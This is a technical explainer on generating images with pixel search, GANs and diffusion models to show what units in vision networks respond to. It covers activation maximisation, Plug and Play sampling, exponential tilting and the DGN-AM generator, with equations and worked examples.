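# Generating images with GANs and diffusion models to show what a neural network's units respond to

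## Background: finding out what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation means making synthetic images that show what part of a neural network responds to. The network is usually a vision network, which takes in a picture and outputs a label such as "bell pepper" or "lawn mower". Along the way it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, and what they represent is learned in training rather than chosen by a person. To find out what one of these numbers tracks, researchers search for an image that makes it as large as possible. Searching over raw pixels tends to produce something like coloured static, so since the mid-2010s researchers have often searched among the images that a second network can produce, using an image generator trained on photographs. The early generators came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), and many later ones are diffusion models.

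### Units and the photographs that activate them

A unit is anything in a network whose activation is a single number. It may be a neuron, a channel (all the neurons that apply one filter at different positions in the image, with their activations averaged) or one of the class outputs. A unit is therefore a function $s$ that maps an image $x$ to a number $s(x)$. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem in the same way. The function is typically differentiable, so one can compute how much the activation would change if any given pixel became slightly brighter.

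The oldest way to study a unit comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while they recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. The same experiment is easy to run on an artificial network. Researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network, record $s(x)$ for each, and keep the highest-scoring ones, called the unit's dataset examples. People commonly look at the top nine. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, warn that these nine may all show one kind of thing even when the unit responds to several. For example, one unit in CaffeNet, a widely used classifier from the early 2010s, responded to both human faces and lion faces.

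Humans and lions at least both have faces. Other neurons mix concepts with no evident connection, which Zhou and colleagues put down to superposition: a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron takes part in representing several of them. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, smaller network that takes the vector of activations $h$ from one layer and rewrites it as a sum

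$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i ,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the layer's activations and $f_i$ is the strength with which that direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once, so for any given image nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Each direction is a sparse-autoencoder feature. Its strength $f_i$ is one number computed from the image, which makes the feature a unit like any other, and often one that is easier to interpret than a neuron.

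### Why make an image when there are photographs

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) gave three reasons for synthesising an image instead of searching a dataset for one. First, the dataset must contain images similar to those the network was trained on, and someone studying another party's network may not know what those were. Second, the space of possible images is so vast that even a suitable dataset may lack the most informative one. Third, a real photograph contains many things at once, so if a picture of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, it is unclear whether the grass contributed. They argued that if a search that started from nothing produces a lawn mower with grass under it, one can be more confident that the grass matters to the unit.

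That last argument holds only if the grass is there because it raised the activation, and not because the procedure that made the image tends to put grass under lawn mowers. This is fairly safe to assume for a search over raw pixels, but much less safe when a trained generator produces the image.

Another weakness of dataset examples is that they depend on an activation cut-off somebody has to choose. Zhou and colleagues argue that, for strong, rare activations, many of the pictures that pass a cut-off are only just above it, so a slightly different cut-off can replace many of them and suggest a different meaning for the unit. By contrast, they say, synthesis easily reaches high activations, but with images that look like nothing in the natural world.

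### Gradient ascent on pixels

Erhan, Bengio and others posed the synthesis problem in 2009 under the name activation maximisation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; s(x).$$

The usual way to attack it is gradient ascent. One starts from an image of random noise $x_0$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \frac{\partial s(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where the derivative holds one entry for every colour value of every pixel and the step size $\eta$ is a small number that the researcher picks by trial. Each step nudges every pixel in whichever direction raises the activation. The derivative comes from backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks, except that here the network's weights stay frozen and the image changes. The loop stops when the activation reaches some target or the step budget runs out. Nothing guarantees that it has found the best image in existence, only one from which small changes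 no longer help much.

The method raises the activation, but the pictures it produces are poor. The 2019 survey applies the rule to CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output, starting from noise. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees fine-grained noise with odd colours. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average of the ImageNet photographs (a collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes) plus a little noise, and followed the gradient of a class output until the classifier's confidence reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable.

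The same paper reached similar results without gradients, by mutating images at random and keeping whichever scored higher, so gradients are not the cause. When each pixel mutated independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99%. When a small auxiliary network computed the pixel colours, which favours symmetric and repeating patterns, the median rose to 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, but people still could not have named the objects.

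The paper's leading explanation is that a classifier learns boundaries that separate one class from another, and these boundaries divide the whole space of possible images, including the enormous part that contains no photographs. The region assigned to "bell pepper" can therefore be far larger than the patch that real bell peppers occupy. CaffeNet's input is 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers, so an upward climb can go in a great many directions, very few of which lead towards photographs. A retraining experiment fits this explanation reasonably well. Adding evolved images to the training set as an extra class reduced median confidence on newly evolved ones from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the improvement seems to have come from learning the look of that particular image type, and fifteen rounds of the same retraining did not help a small network for handwritten digits.

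The unreadable images do reflect something about what the classifiers learned. Many contain something that belongs to the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or orange against blue for a starfish, and people can often spot it after reading the label. Some of the content is also shared between networks. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images on one ImageNet classifier and fed them to a second that differed only in its random initial weights. On average, the two networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6.1%. But a person who does not already know the label cannot tell from the images what the classifier learned, and an intermediate neuron or a sparse-autoencoder feature has no label to consult.

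### Hand-made remedies

Between roughly 2013 and 2017 researchers devised a series of constraints to make the pixel search behave:

- subtract a penalty on extreme pixel values;
- subtract the total variation, a sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth areas;
- blur the image slightly at every step;
- jitter it, by shifting, rotating or rescaling at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up;
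- penalise high frequencies by smoothing the gradient, while leaving the image itself alone.

These techniques are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) visualises sparse-autoencoder features by optimising pixels with the first two penalties. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies activation maximisation to directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". It finds that the naive version often produces high-frequency artefacts, so it uses random rotation, scaling and cropping. Zhou and colleagues place two newer methods, MACO and VITAL, in the same broad family.

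The remedies mostly repair local flaws. Colours become plausible and the static goes away, but the "bell pepper" image now shows several pieces of pepper scattered about the frame, where a photograph would show one pepper. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found similar duplicated fragments in images of milk cans, and reduced them by confining the late stages of the search to the centre of the image. The fragments have two possible causes. The network may have learned only the parts that distinguish a pepper, such as shiny green skin, and nothing about its overall shape. Or it may have learned the shape, but the pixel search produces fragments because adding another patch of shiny skin is easier than coordinating the whole picture. Nguyen and colleagues raise both possibilities in the survey, and the pixel-search images alone are not enough to determine which is right.

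### How a GAN makes an image

A generator that already produces whole, coherent objects would take over the job of coordinating the picture. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced one way to train such a thing. It involves two networks. The generator $G$ takes in a vector of random numbers $z$, the code, and puts out an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes in an image and puts out its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data and not from $G$. The two pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

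$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first draws a batch of real images and a batch of codes, and adjusts $D$ to tell real images from generated ones more accurately. The second draws fresh codes and adjusts $G$ so that $D$ makes more mistakes. "Generative Adversarial Nets" compares $G$ to counterfeiters and $D$ to the police. Early in training, $D$ rejects the crude output of $G$ with such high confidence that the second term is nearly flat and gives $G$ little to learn from, so in practice the paper recommends training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

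If the networks have unlimited capacity, the game provably has one optimum, where generated images follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs ½ everywhere. This guarantee does not extend to real networks. A common failure is collapse, in which $G$ maps many different codes to the same image and loses much of the variety in the data.

After training, generating images requires only $G$. It turns a code into an image in a single pass, and it is differentiable, so backpropagation can carry the gradient of a unit's activation through the image to the code. A GAN can generate natural-looking images, but it provides no formula for how probable a given image is.

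### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model reaches its picture gradually. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, one first defines a way to ruin images. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ according to a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and on their schedule the weight on the original image, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, ends at about 0.006, which leaves nothing recognisable of the image.

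Training teaches the network $\epsilon_\theta$ to identify the noise, without a second network to compete against. Each training step mixes a real image with random noise by the formula above, using a randomly chosen step number, and gives the network the mixture and that number. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error between the network's output and the noise used in the mixture.

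To generate an image, one starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards through the steps:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z .$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the single-step factor whose running product is $\bar\alpha_t$. Each step removes a small share of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$. The broad layout of the image tends to settle before the details. Generating one image takes as many runs of the network as there are steps, whereas a GAN takes one run, though later samplers use far fewer than 1,000 steps. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (Luo, Wehbe and colleagues, 2023) uses 50 to synthesise images for regions of the human brain.

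Halfway through this process $x_t$ is still a noisy mess, and most vision networks trained on clean photographs. Rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the finished picture at any step:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

The estimate is blurry at first and sharpens as $t$ falls. It gives researchers something to show the unit before the image is done.

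Many current diffusion models work on compressed images instead of pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this approach to save computation. A separate, already trained autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller array, the latent, and can decode a latent back into nearly the same image. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only on latents, and the decoder turns the last one into pixels. The same paper added cross-attention layers, through which a conditioning vector, usually made from a text prompt, influences every denoising step. The model draws a lawn mower when the prompt is "a lawn mower", and an arbitrary plausible picture when the prompt is empty.

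### Searching only where the generator can go

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues noted that a classifier models the probability of a label given an image, but not the probability of the image itself. They suggested that a model of both could discount images that look like static, but the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet-sized pictures. Two years later, Nguyen and colleagues put a generator trained with a GAN objective in front of the network under study.

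Activation maximisation on pixels searches for the image $x$ with the highest $s(x)$. The GAN version searches instead for the code $z$ with the highest $s(G(z))$, taking gradient steps on $z$. A single step in code space can change the whole object, so the optimiser doesn't have to build it from independent pixels. With a diffusion model, one can steer each denoising step towards higher activation, or optimise the starting noise or the conditioning vector. In all these methods, the trained generator determines which images the search can reach. Static and other patterns the generator cannot draw are hard to reach, even if the unit responds to one of them more strongly than to anything else.

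## The objective: high activation and a natural image at once

Running the search through a trained generator keeps static out of the images, but a slightly less natural image will often activate the unit more, so researchers have to decide how much naturalness to give up for higher activation. Two papers, ten years apart, framed this trade-off as a problem about probabilities, and one can read the GAN and diffusion methods as different attempts to solve it.

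### Three terms in one update

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, start from Bayes' rule. Write $y$ for the event that an image belongs to a chosen class, such as "cardoon", a thistle-like plant. Then

$$p(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p(x)\, p(y \mid x),$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to a factor that does not depend on $x$". The classifier supplies $p(y \mid x)$. The other factor, $p(x)$, is the prior, the probability of the image among natural images. Static that the classifier confidently labels "cardoon" has a high $p(y\mid x)$ and a tiny $p(x)$, so the product is tiny too.

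The next job is to produce images that follow this distribution. The simplest general-purpose sampler proposes a small random change to the current image, compares the probabilities before and after, and accepts or rejects the change accordingly. This is slow, and it needs an actual value for $p(x)$, which a GAN, for instance, cannot provide. A Langevin sampler adds a step in the direction in which the log-probability rises. With small enough steps almost every proposal would pass the test, so Nguyen and colleagues skip it, and then only the gradient is needed. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the gradient splits into two parts:

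$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1\, g_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon_2\, g_{\text{class}} + \epsilon_3\, n.$$

Here $g_{\text{prior}}$ is the gradient of $\log p(x)$ at the current image, $g_{\text{class}}$ is the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ at the same image, and $n$ is Gaussian noise of variance 1, drawn afresh at each step. The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards a generic natural image of any class, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards higher confidence in the chosen class, and the last term moves it randomly. Without noise, the image would settle at a nearby peak in probability. With the right amount of noise, the process samples images roughly in proportion to their probability.

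Strictly, the correct setting is $\epsilon_1 = \epsilon_2 = \epsilon_3^2/2$. Nguyen and colleagues set the three numbers separately because that worked better. The sampler then targets a distorted version of $p(x\mid y)$. Less noise concentrates this distribution on its peaks, and a larger $\epsilon_2$ gives the class more weight relative to the prior.

Several older methods turn out to be special settings of the same update.

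| Method | $\epsilon_1$ | $\epsilon_2$ | $\epsilon_3$ | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent on pixels | 0 | 1 | 0 | all images equally likely |
| Pixel search with a penalty on extreme values | $\lambda$ | 1 | 0 | a Gaussian around the average image |
| 2016 search over GAN codes | $\lambda$ | 1 | 0 | a Gaussian over codes, and only images the generator can draw |
| Plug and Play, in pixels | 1 | $10^5$ | 25.6 | learned from images |
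| Plug and Play, in codes (best version) | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | $10^{-17}$ | learned through the code |

The second row works because the log of a Gaussian is a downward parabola, whose gradient at $x$ points towards the centre and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The update becomes $x_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)x_t + \partial \log p(y\mid x_t)/\partial x_t$, so every step shrinks the image slightly towards the average. Blurring has the same role but uses a different shrinking operation. Jitter fits this description less well because nobody can write down the $p(x)$ it corresponds to.

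None of the first three rows includes noise, so the images can vary only if the starting points differ, and even then they often end up nearly the same.

The methods in the last two rows differ less in practice from the earlier ones than the theory suggests. The pixel version used substantial noise, but its images grew blurry and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. The best version uses so little noise that it is close to gradient ascent with a learned prior. Nguyen and colleagues kept the noise term so that the method would remain a proper sampler, but found that more noise often made the images worse. The prior mattered much more than the noise. When they removed it, a search for planetariums stayed on one planetarium, and when they made it too strong, the search drifted through generic images that had little to do with the class.

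The formula is also harder to apply to a hidden neuron, which has an activation but no $p(y\mid x)$. Nguyen and colleagues constructed one by dividing the exponential of the neuron's activation by the sum of the exponentials for all channels at the same position in the image. The search can raise that ratio by exciting the neuron or by suppressing the other channels there. Class outputs have the same ambiguity. The gradient of a class's log-probability is the gradient of its raw output minus a term that depends on every class, so following it also pushes the competing classes down. This is correct under Bayes' rule, but someone who wants to know what one unit responds to may prefer to use its activation directly.

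### The closest distribution with the required activation

Zhou and colleagues do so. They set a target $m$ and consider every distribution $q$ over images whose mean activation is at least $m$. Among these they look for the one closest to the distribution $p$ of natural images, where "closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(x) - \log p(x)\big].$$

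The divergence is the average, over images drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each image is under $q$ than under $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If $q$ contains only 1% of all photographs, in their original proportions, each of them is 100 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, and the divergence is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. The divergence is infinite if $q$ produces images that $p$ never produces.

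The answer is to reweight natural images by an exponential of the activation, an operation known as exponential tilting:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big].$$

$Z(\beta)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. For any $q$, split $\log (q/p)$ into $\log (q/q_\beta) + \log (q_\beta/p)$. By definition the second piece equals $\beta s(x) - \log Z(\beta)$, so averaging over $q$ gives

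$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta).$$

We choose $\beta$ so that $q_\beta$ has a mean activation of exactly $m$. Any $q$ that meets the target has $\mathbb{E}_q[s] \ge m$, so the last two terms of its divergence from $p$ sum to at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$, which is the full divergence of $q_\beta$ from $p$. The remaining term is never negative and is zero only when $q = q_\beta$. Therefore $q_\beta$ is closer to $p$ than any other distribution that meets the target.

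The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution $q_\beta$ favours high activation. At $\beta = 0$ it is the distribution of natural images, which is the solution whenever natural images already meet the target. Above zero, an image whose activation is one higher than another's has its probability relative to that image multiplied by $e^\beta$. The mean activation rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of $s$ under $q_\beta$, so each attainable target above the natural mean has exactly one $\beta$, which a bisection search will find. Raising the target slightly increases the divergence by $\beta$ per unit of extra activation. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the range of the unit's activations. With $\beta = 2$, a neuron whose activations span 0 to 1 can favour one image over another by a factor of about 7, while one whose activations span 0 to 50 can do so by $e^{100}$.

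The gradient of $\log q_\beta$ is $\partial \log p/\partial x + \beta\, \partial s/\partial x$. These are the first two terms of the Plug and Play update, with $\beta$ corresponding to the ratio $\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1$. Setting $s(x) = \log p(y\mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$ recovers Bayes' rule, so the 2016 objective is a special case of the 2026 objective.

### Keeping only what passes a cut-off

Dataset examples come from a stricter requirement, that every image exceeds some activation $c$, not just the average. The closest distribution to $p$ that satisfies this is $p$ restricted to images with activation above $c$. Its divergence from $p$ is $-\log P(s > c)$, where $P(s > c)$ is the share of natural images above the cut-off. Tilting never moves further from natural images than a cut-off with the same mean activation, because $q_\beta$ has the smallest divergence of all distributions with that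 mean.

The two methods can be compared exactly in one dimension. Suppose an "image" is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, $p = N(0,1)$, and its activation is the number itself, $s(x) = x$. Keeping only $x > 1$ retains 15.9% of the draws, with a mean of 1.53 and a divergence of $-\log 0.159 = 1.84$. Tilting multiplies the normal density $e^{-x^2/2}$ by $e^{\beta x}$. Completing the square shows that the result is another normal distribution, $N(\beta, 1)$, with divergence $\beta^2/2$. Setting $\beta = 1.53$ gives the same mean with a divergence of only 1.16.

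The two distributions have the same mean but different shapes. With the cut-off, 14% of the draws lie between 1.0 and 1.1, and only 4% exceed 2.5. With tilting, 16% exceed 2.5, but 30% fall below the cut-off of 1. The draws that pass the cut-off crowd closer to it as the required activation becomes rarer. With a cut-off of 4, they are on average only 0.23 above it.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar comparison in two dimensions. Their $p$ was a mixture of four round clusters centred at $(\pm 2, \pm 2)$, each with standard deviation 0.8. The activation depended only on a point's direction from the origin. It was 0 towards the upper-right cluster, rose to 8 in the opposite direction, and averaged 4 under $p$. For target means of 5, 6 and 7, they adjusted the cut-off and $\beta$ until both distributions had the target mean. They measured how much distributions differed using total variation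 distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

| Target mean | Distance from $p$: cut-off / tilting | Change when the target rises by 0.08: cut-off / tilting | Share of points above the cut-off that lie within 0.05 of it: cut-off / tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 / 0.150 | 0.017 / 0.013 | 1.03% / 1.01% |
| 6 | 0.418 / 0.314 | 0.032 / 0.015 | 1.40% / 1.04% |
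| 7 | 0.620 / 0.510 | 0.035 / 0.019 | 1.86% / 0.83% |

Tilting does better in every cell, though the crowding effect is small and almost absent at the lowest target. The effect is small because a cut-off's distance from $p$ equals the share of points it removes, so even the strictest setting kept 38% of them. Picking the top nine photographs from a million is far more extreme, and the Gaussian calculation is a better guide to it than this experiment.

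Weighting each photograph in a finite collection by $e^{\beta s}$ instead of discarding the low scorers doesn't solve the problem either. As $\beta$ grows, nearly all the weight moves to the highest-scoring photograph.

### The single best image

Activation maximisation with a prior looks for the peak of the tilted distribution:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\log p(x) + \beta s(x)\big].$$

The pixel methods with penalties have this form, but they use a hand-designed penalty instead of $-\log p(x)$. In the one-dimensional example, the peak of $N(\beta,1)$ is at $\beta$, in the middle of the samples, and looks like a sensible summary of them.

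This fails in high dimensions. Take 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, let the activation be the first coordinate, and set $\beta = 5$. Tilting moves the first coordinate's mean to 5 and does not change the other 9,999. The squared length of a typical sample is about $10{,}000 + 25$, so its length is very close to 100. The best point is $(5, 0, 0, \dots, 0)$, with length 5. Its density is about $e^{5000}$ times that of a typical sample, yet samples almost never land near it. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound for Gaussians that puts the chance of a sample falling within a distance of 50 of the best point below $e^{-1400}$. The activation can't be used to detect this difference, because it is 5 at the best point and about 5 in the samples.

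The reason is that zero is the most likely value for each of the other coordinates, but a random draw almost never has all of them near zero at once. In a photograph, the counterparts of these coordinates might be the grain of a wall or the position of every blade of grass. They vary from picture to picture, but the optimum sets them all to their most probable value. Zhou and colleagues also show that an imprecise optimiser doesn't help, because small random errors leave it near the peak. The errors would have to be about as large as the samples' own spread to reach typical samples.

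Trained image models show something similar. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes an algorithm that finds images with very high density under a diffusion model. It found blurry pictures and cartoons that had higher densities than the model's regular samples, although the training sets contained no cartoons. The same happened in latent diffusion models. Density was correlated with how much information an image contains, measured by JPEG file size. So even a very good $p(x)$ would not make the best image look like a photograph.

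A cartoon may still be useful, since some readers will find it clearer than a photograph if it keeps the face that activates a unit and drops the wallpaper behind it. But it is poor evidence of what natural images that activate the unit usually contain. The optimum also depends on the coordinates used to measure density, so the most probable code may not produce the most probable image. A distribution of images is the same in any coordinates.

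### Drawing samples

The remaining option is to draw several images from $q_\beta$ and see what they share and how they differ. Nguyen and colleagues did this for a neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier, that other researchers had identified as a face detector. They ran ten chains of 200 steps and discarded images for which the neuron's manufactured probability was below 0.97. The rest included human faces at various angles, but also dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets, a range that a single optimised face would not have revealed.

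Sampling exactly from $q_\beta$ is infeasible for real images, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with EnergyDPS, which shifts each denoising step of a diffusion model towards higher activation. Other diffusion methods optimise a text prompt instead, which limits $q$ to distributions that some prompt can produce.

On the four-cluster problem, Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with retrieval from a finite pool and with optimisation under a penalty, again at mean activations of 5, 6 and 7. EnergyDPS stayed closest to $p$ in KL divergence at every level, but the test favoured it in two ways. EnergyDPS used the exact gradient of the noised mixture, which no one has for photographs. The optimisation method used a penalty that favoured points higher up the plane, wherever the clusters were, so it was bound to end up far from $p$. The result supports EnergyDPS as an approximate sampler in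 a simple case, but it is weak evidence about how a well-chosen penalty would compare.

### What has to be true for this to work

The distribution $q_\beta$ is defined relative to $p$. If $p(x) = 0$ then $q_\beta(x) = 0$, so a unit driven mainly by an unnatural texture will appear to prefer the nearest natural image. Where $p(x)$ is tiny but not zero, a large $\beta$ can multiply it by an enormous factor. The result then depends on the exact value of $p(x)$ for the images a generator has learned least about.

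Zhou and colleagues argue for natural images as the reference because people can interpret them and the network under study learned from them. They concede that a prior based on natural images can miss evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural. In one test, they replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. One automatic image-quality score, averaged over 100 units, fell from 0.579 to 0.479, while another barely moved, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. That is very plausible, but both scores measure how good a picture looks, not whether it shows what the unit responds to.

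The other large assumption is that mean activation measures faithfulness. One problem is that the mean depends on the activation's scale. If a positive activation $s$ is replaced with $s^2$, squaring the cut-off still selects the same images, but tilting by $e^{\beta s^2}$ gives a different distribution from tilting by $e^{\beta s}$. A sparse-autoencoder feature also has a separate strength at every position in the image, and these must be combined into one number. Zhou and colleagues use 30% of the maximum plus 70% of the average over positions, partly because the maximum alone encouraged repetitive textures.

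The theory also doesn't determine which mean activation to target, and the choice can change the picture. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues found that samples at lower activations showed green courts with line markings, often without a ball, while samples at high activations consistently showed a tennis ball against varying backgrounds. In their main comparisons, they set the target near the activation of the top four ImageNet photographs, so the target still depends on dataset examples.

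## GANs: searching the generator's code

Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 method, deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM), adjusts only the code and leaves the generator and the network under study unchanged. Its results depend heavily on what the numbers in the code represent, which differs between its generator and an ordinary GAN.

### A generator that rebuilds photographs

An ordinary GAN learns to turn random codes into images, whereas the generator in DGN-AM learned to invert part of a classifier, CaffeNet. CaffeNet has five convolutional layers, in which each number describes one patch of the image, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each number depends on the whole image. The first fully connected layer, fc6, reduces an image to 4,096 numbers, about one for every 38 colour values in the original. The generator was trained to rebuild the image from these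 numbers.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, devised the training procedure. Write $E(x)$ for the fc6 code of a photograph $x$, and $\hat x = G(E(x))$ for the rebuilt image. The generator minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{img}} \|\hat x - x\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{feat}} \|C(\hat x) - C(x)\|^2 - \lambda_{\text{adv}} \log D(\hat x).$$

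The image loss compares the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel. The feature loss compares them after both have passed through $C$, which is CaffeNet up to the end of its convolutional layers. The adversarial loss is low when the discriminator $D$ classifies the rebuilt image as real. $D$ trains alongside the generator, while $E$ and $C$ stay frozen.

No single loss would be enough to train the generator. The fc6 code does not record the exact position of every detail, so a generator trained only on the image loss averages over the possible positions, which produces a blur. Dosovitskiy and Brox illustrate this with black and white stripes, where a plain grey image has half the Euclidean error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe width. The feature loss is less sensitive to exact position but still sensitive to edges and textures. However, many unnatural images have the same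 features as a given photograph, so using the feature loss alone produces high-frequency artefacts. The adversarial loss removes them by favouring realistic images. Adversarial training alone is unstable, and Dosovitskiy and Brox found that adding the image loss stabilised it.

Every code used in training came from a photograph, so this generator, unlike a standard GAN, has no built-in distribution for sampling random codes. A search can easily reach a combination of 4,096 numbers that no photograph would produce, and nothing in training determines what image the generator makes from it.

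### One step of the search

The search looks for the code

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \big[\, s(G(z)) - \lambda \|z\| \,\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

It starts from a random code and repeats four operations:

1. Run the code through the generator to get an image.
2. Run the image through the network under study and read off the unit's activation.
3. Backpropagate from the activation to the pixels, and on through the generator to the code.
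4. Move the code a small step along this gradient, less the small penalty on its length, and clip each entry to between 0 and $3\sigma$.

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that entry over the codes of real validation photographs. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 never outputs negative numbers. Clipping is a crude way to keep codes in the range that photographs produce, but Nguyen and colleagues found it improved the images substantially.

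A toy case shows how the gradient travels. Suppose an image has three pixels, a code has two numbers, and the generator draws

$$x_1 = z_1, \qquad x_2 = z_1, \qquad x_3 = z_1 z_2,$$

so that the first two pixels always match. Let the unit's activation be $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$. At the code $(1, 0.5)$ the image is $(1, 1, 0.5)$ and the activation is 1.5. The gradient with respect to the pixels is $(3, -2, 1)$. To carry it back to the code, multiply each entry by the rate at which that pixel changes with each code number, and add up:

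$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_1} = 3\cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0.5 = 1.5, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_2} = 3\cdot 0 - 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1 = 1.$$

With a step size of 0.1, the code moves to $(1.15, 0.6)$. The new image is $(1.15, 1.15, 0.69)$, and its activation is 1.84. The penalty would change the new code by no more than 0.001. If the first entry were clipped at 1.1, the activation would be 1.76.

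A pixel search with the same step size would move the image to $(1.3, 0.8, 0.6)$, with an activation of 2.9. It gains much more by pushing the first two pixels apart, but no code produces that image. One number in the code controls both pixels, so the opposing pushes of 3 and −2 mostly cancel in the code gradient. A real generator similarly suppresses the static that a pixel search would build up.

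Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty weight, the step size and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was, so the settings they rejected may have produced higher activations than the published pictures did.

### Why the code came from a fully connected layer

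Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained generators for several layers of CaffeNet, and Nguyen and colleagues compared those for the third and fifth convolutional layers, fc6 and fc7. Codes from the convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, like the scattered pieces of pepper that pixel searches produce, while codes from the fully connected layers gave whole objects, with the best coming from fc6.

Searching works better with codes from fc6 than with codes from the earlier convolutional layers, even though the generators rebuild photographs better from the earlier layers, which keep more detail. When a code comes from a photograph, its entries are already consistent with one another about what is in the picture, but a search has to create that consistency from scratch. Each entry in a convolutional layer describes only a small patch, so the search must adjust patches all over the image without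 any entry that specifies whether it should contain one robin or four. The entries of fc6 carry information about the number, position and size of objects, so changing one entry can alter the image in a coordinated way. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the convolutional codes may also be harder to search because they contain many more numbers, but they did not separate the two possible explanations.

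The comparison helps show whether CaffeNet learned the shape of a whole pepper or only its shiny skin. Only the code layer changed, while the unit and classifier stayed the same, yet the images changed from fragments to objects. The search method can therefore produce fragments, which makes them poor evidence that a classifier hasn't learned overall shape. Nguyen and colleagues go further and conclude that the class outputs do capture global structure. That conclusion needs separate evidence that the structure doesn't come from the generator, and they looked for this evidence using networks trained on altered images.

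They also checked whether the generator was reproducing photographs from its training set. For a sample of synthetic images, they looked up the closest training photographs of the same class, by pixel distance and by distance in each of CaffeNet's eight layers, and found no sign of copying.

### Hidden units

A generator trained to rebuild whole photographs might fail on hidden units, because many of them respond to a corner, a texture or part of an object. Nguyen and colleagues made pictures for units in all eight layers of CaffeNet and compared them with pixel-search pictures of the same units from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. The two methods often showed the same feature, and the generator's colours and textures looked more natural, except for human and animal faces, which it drew badly.

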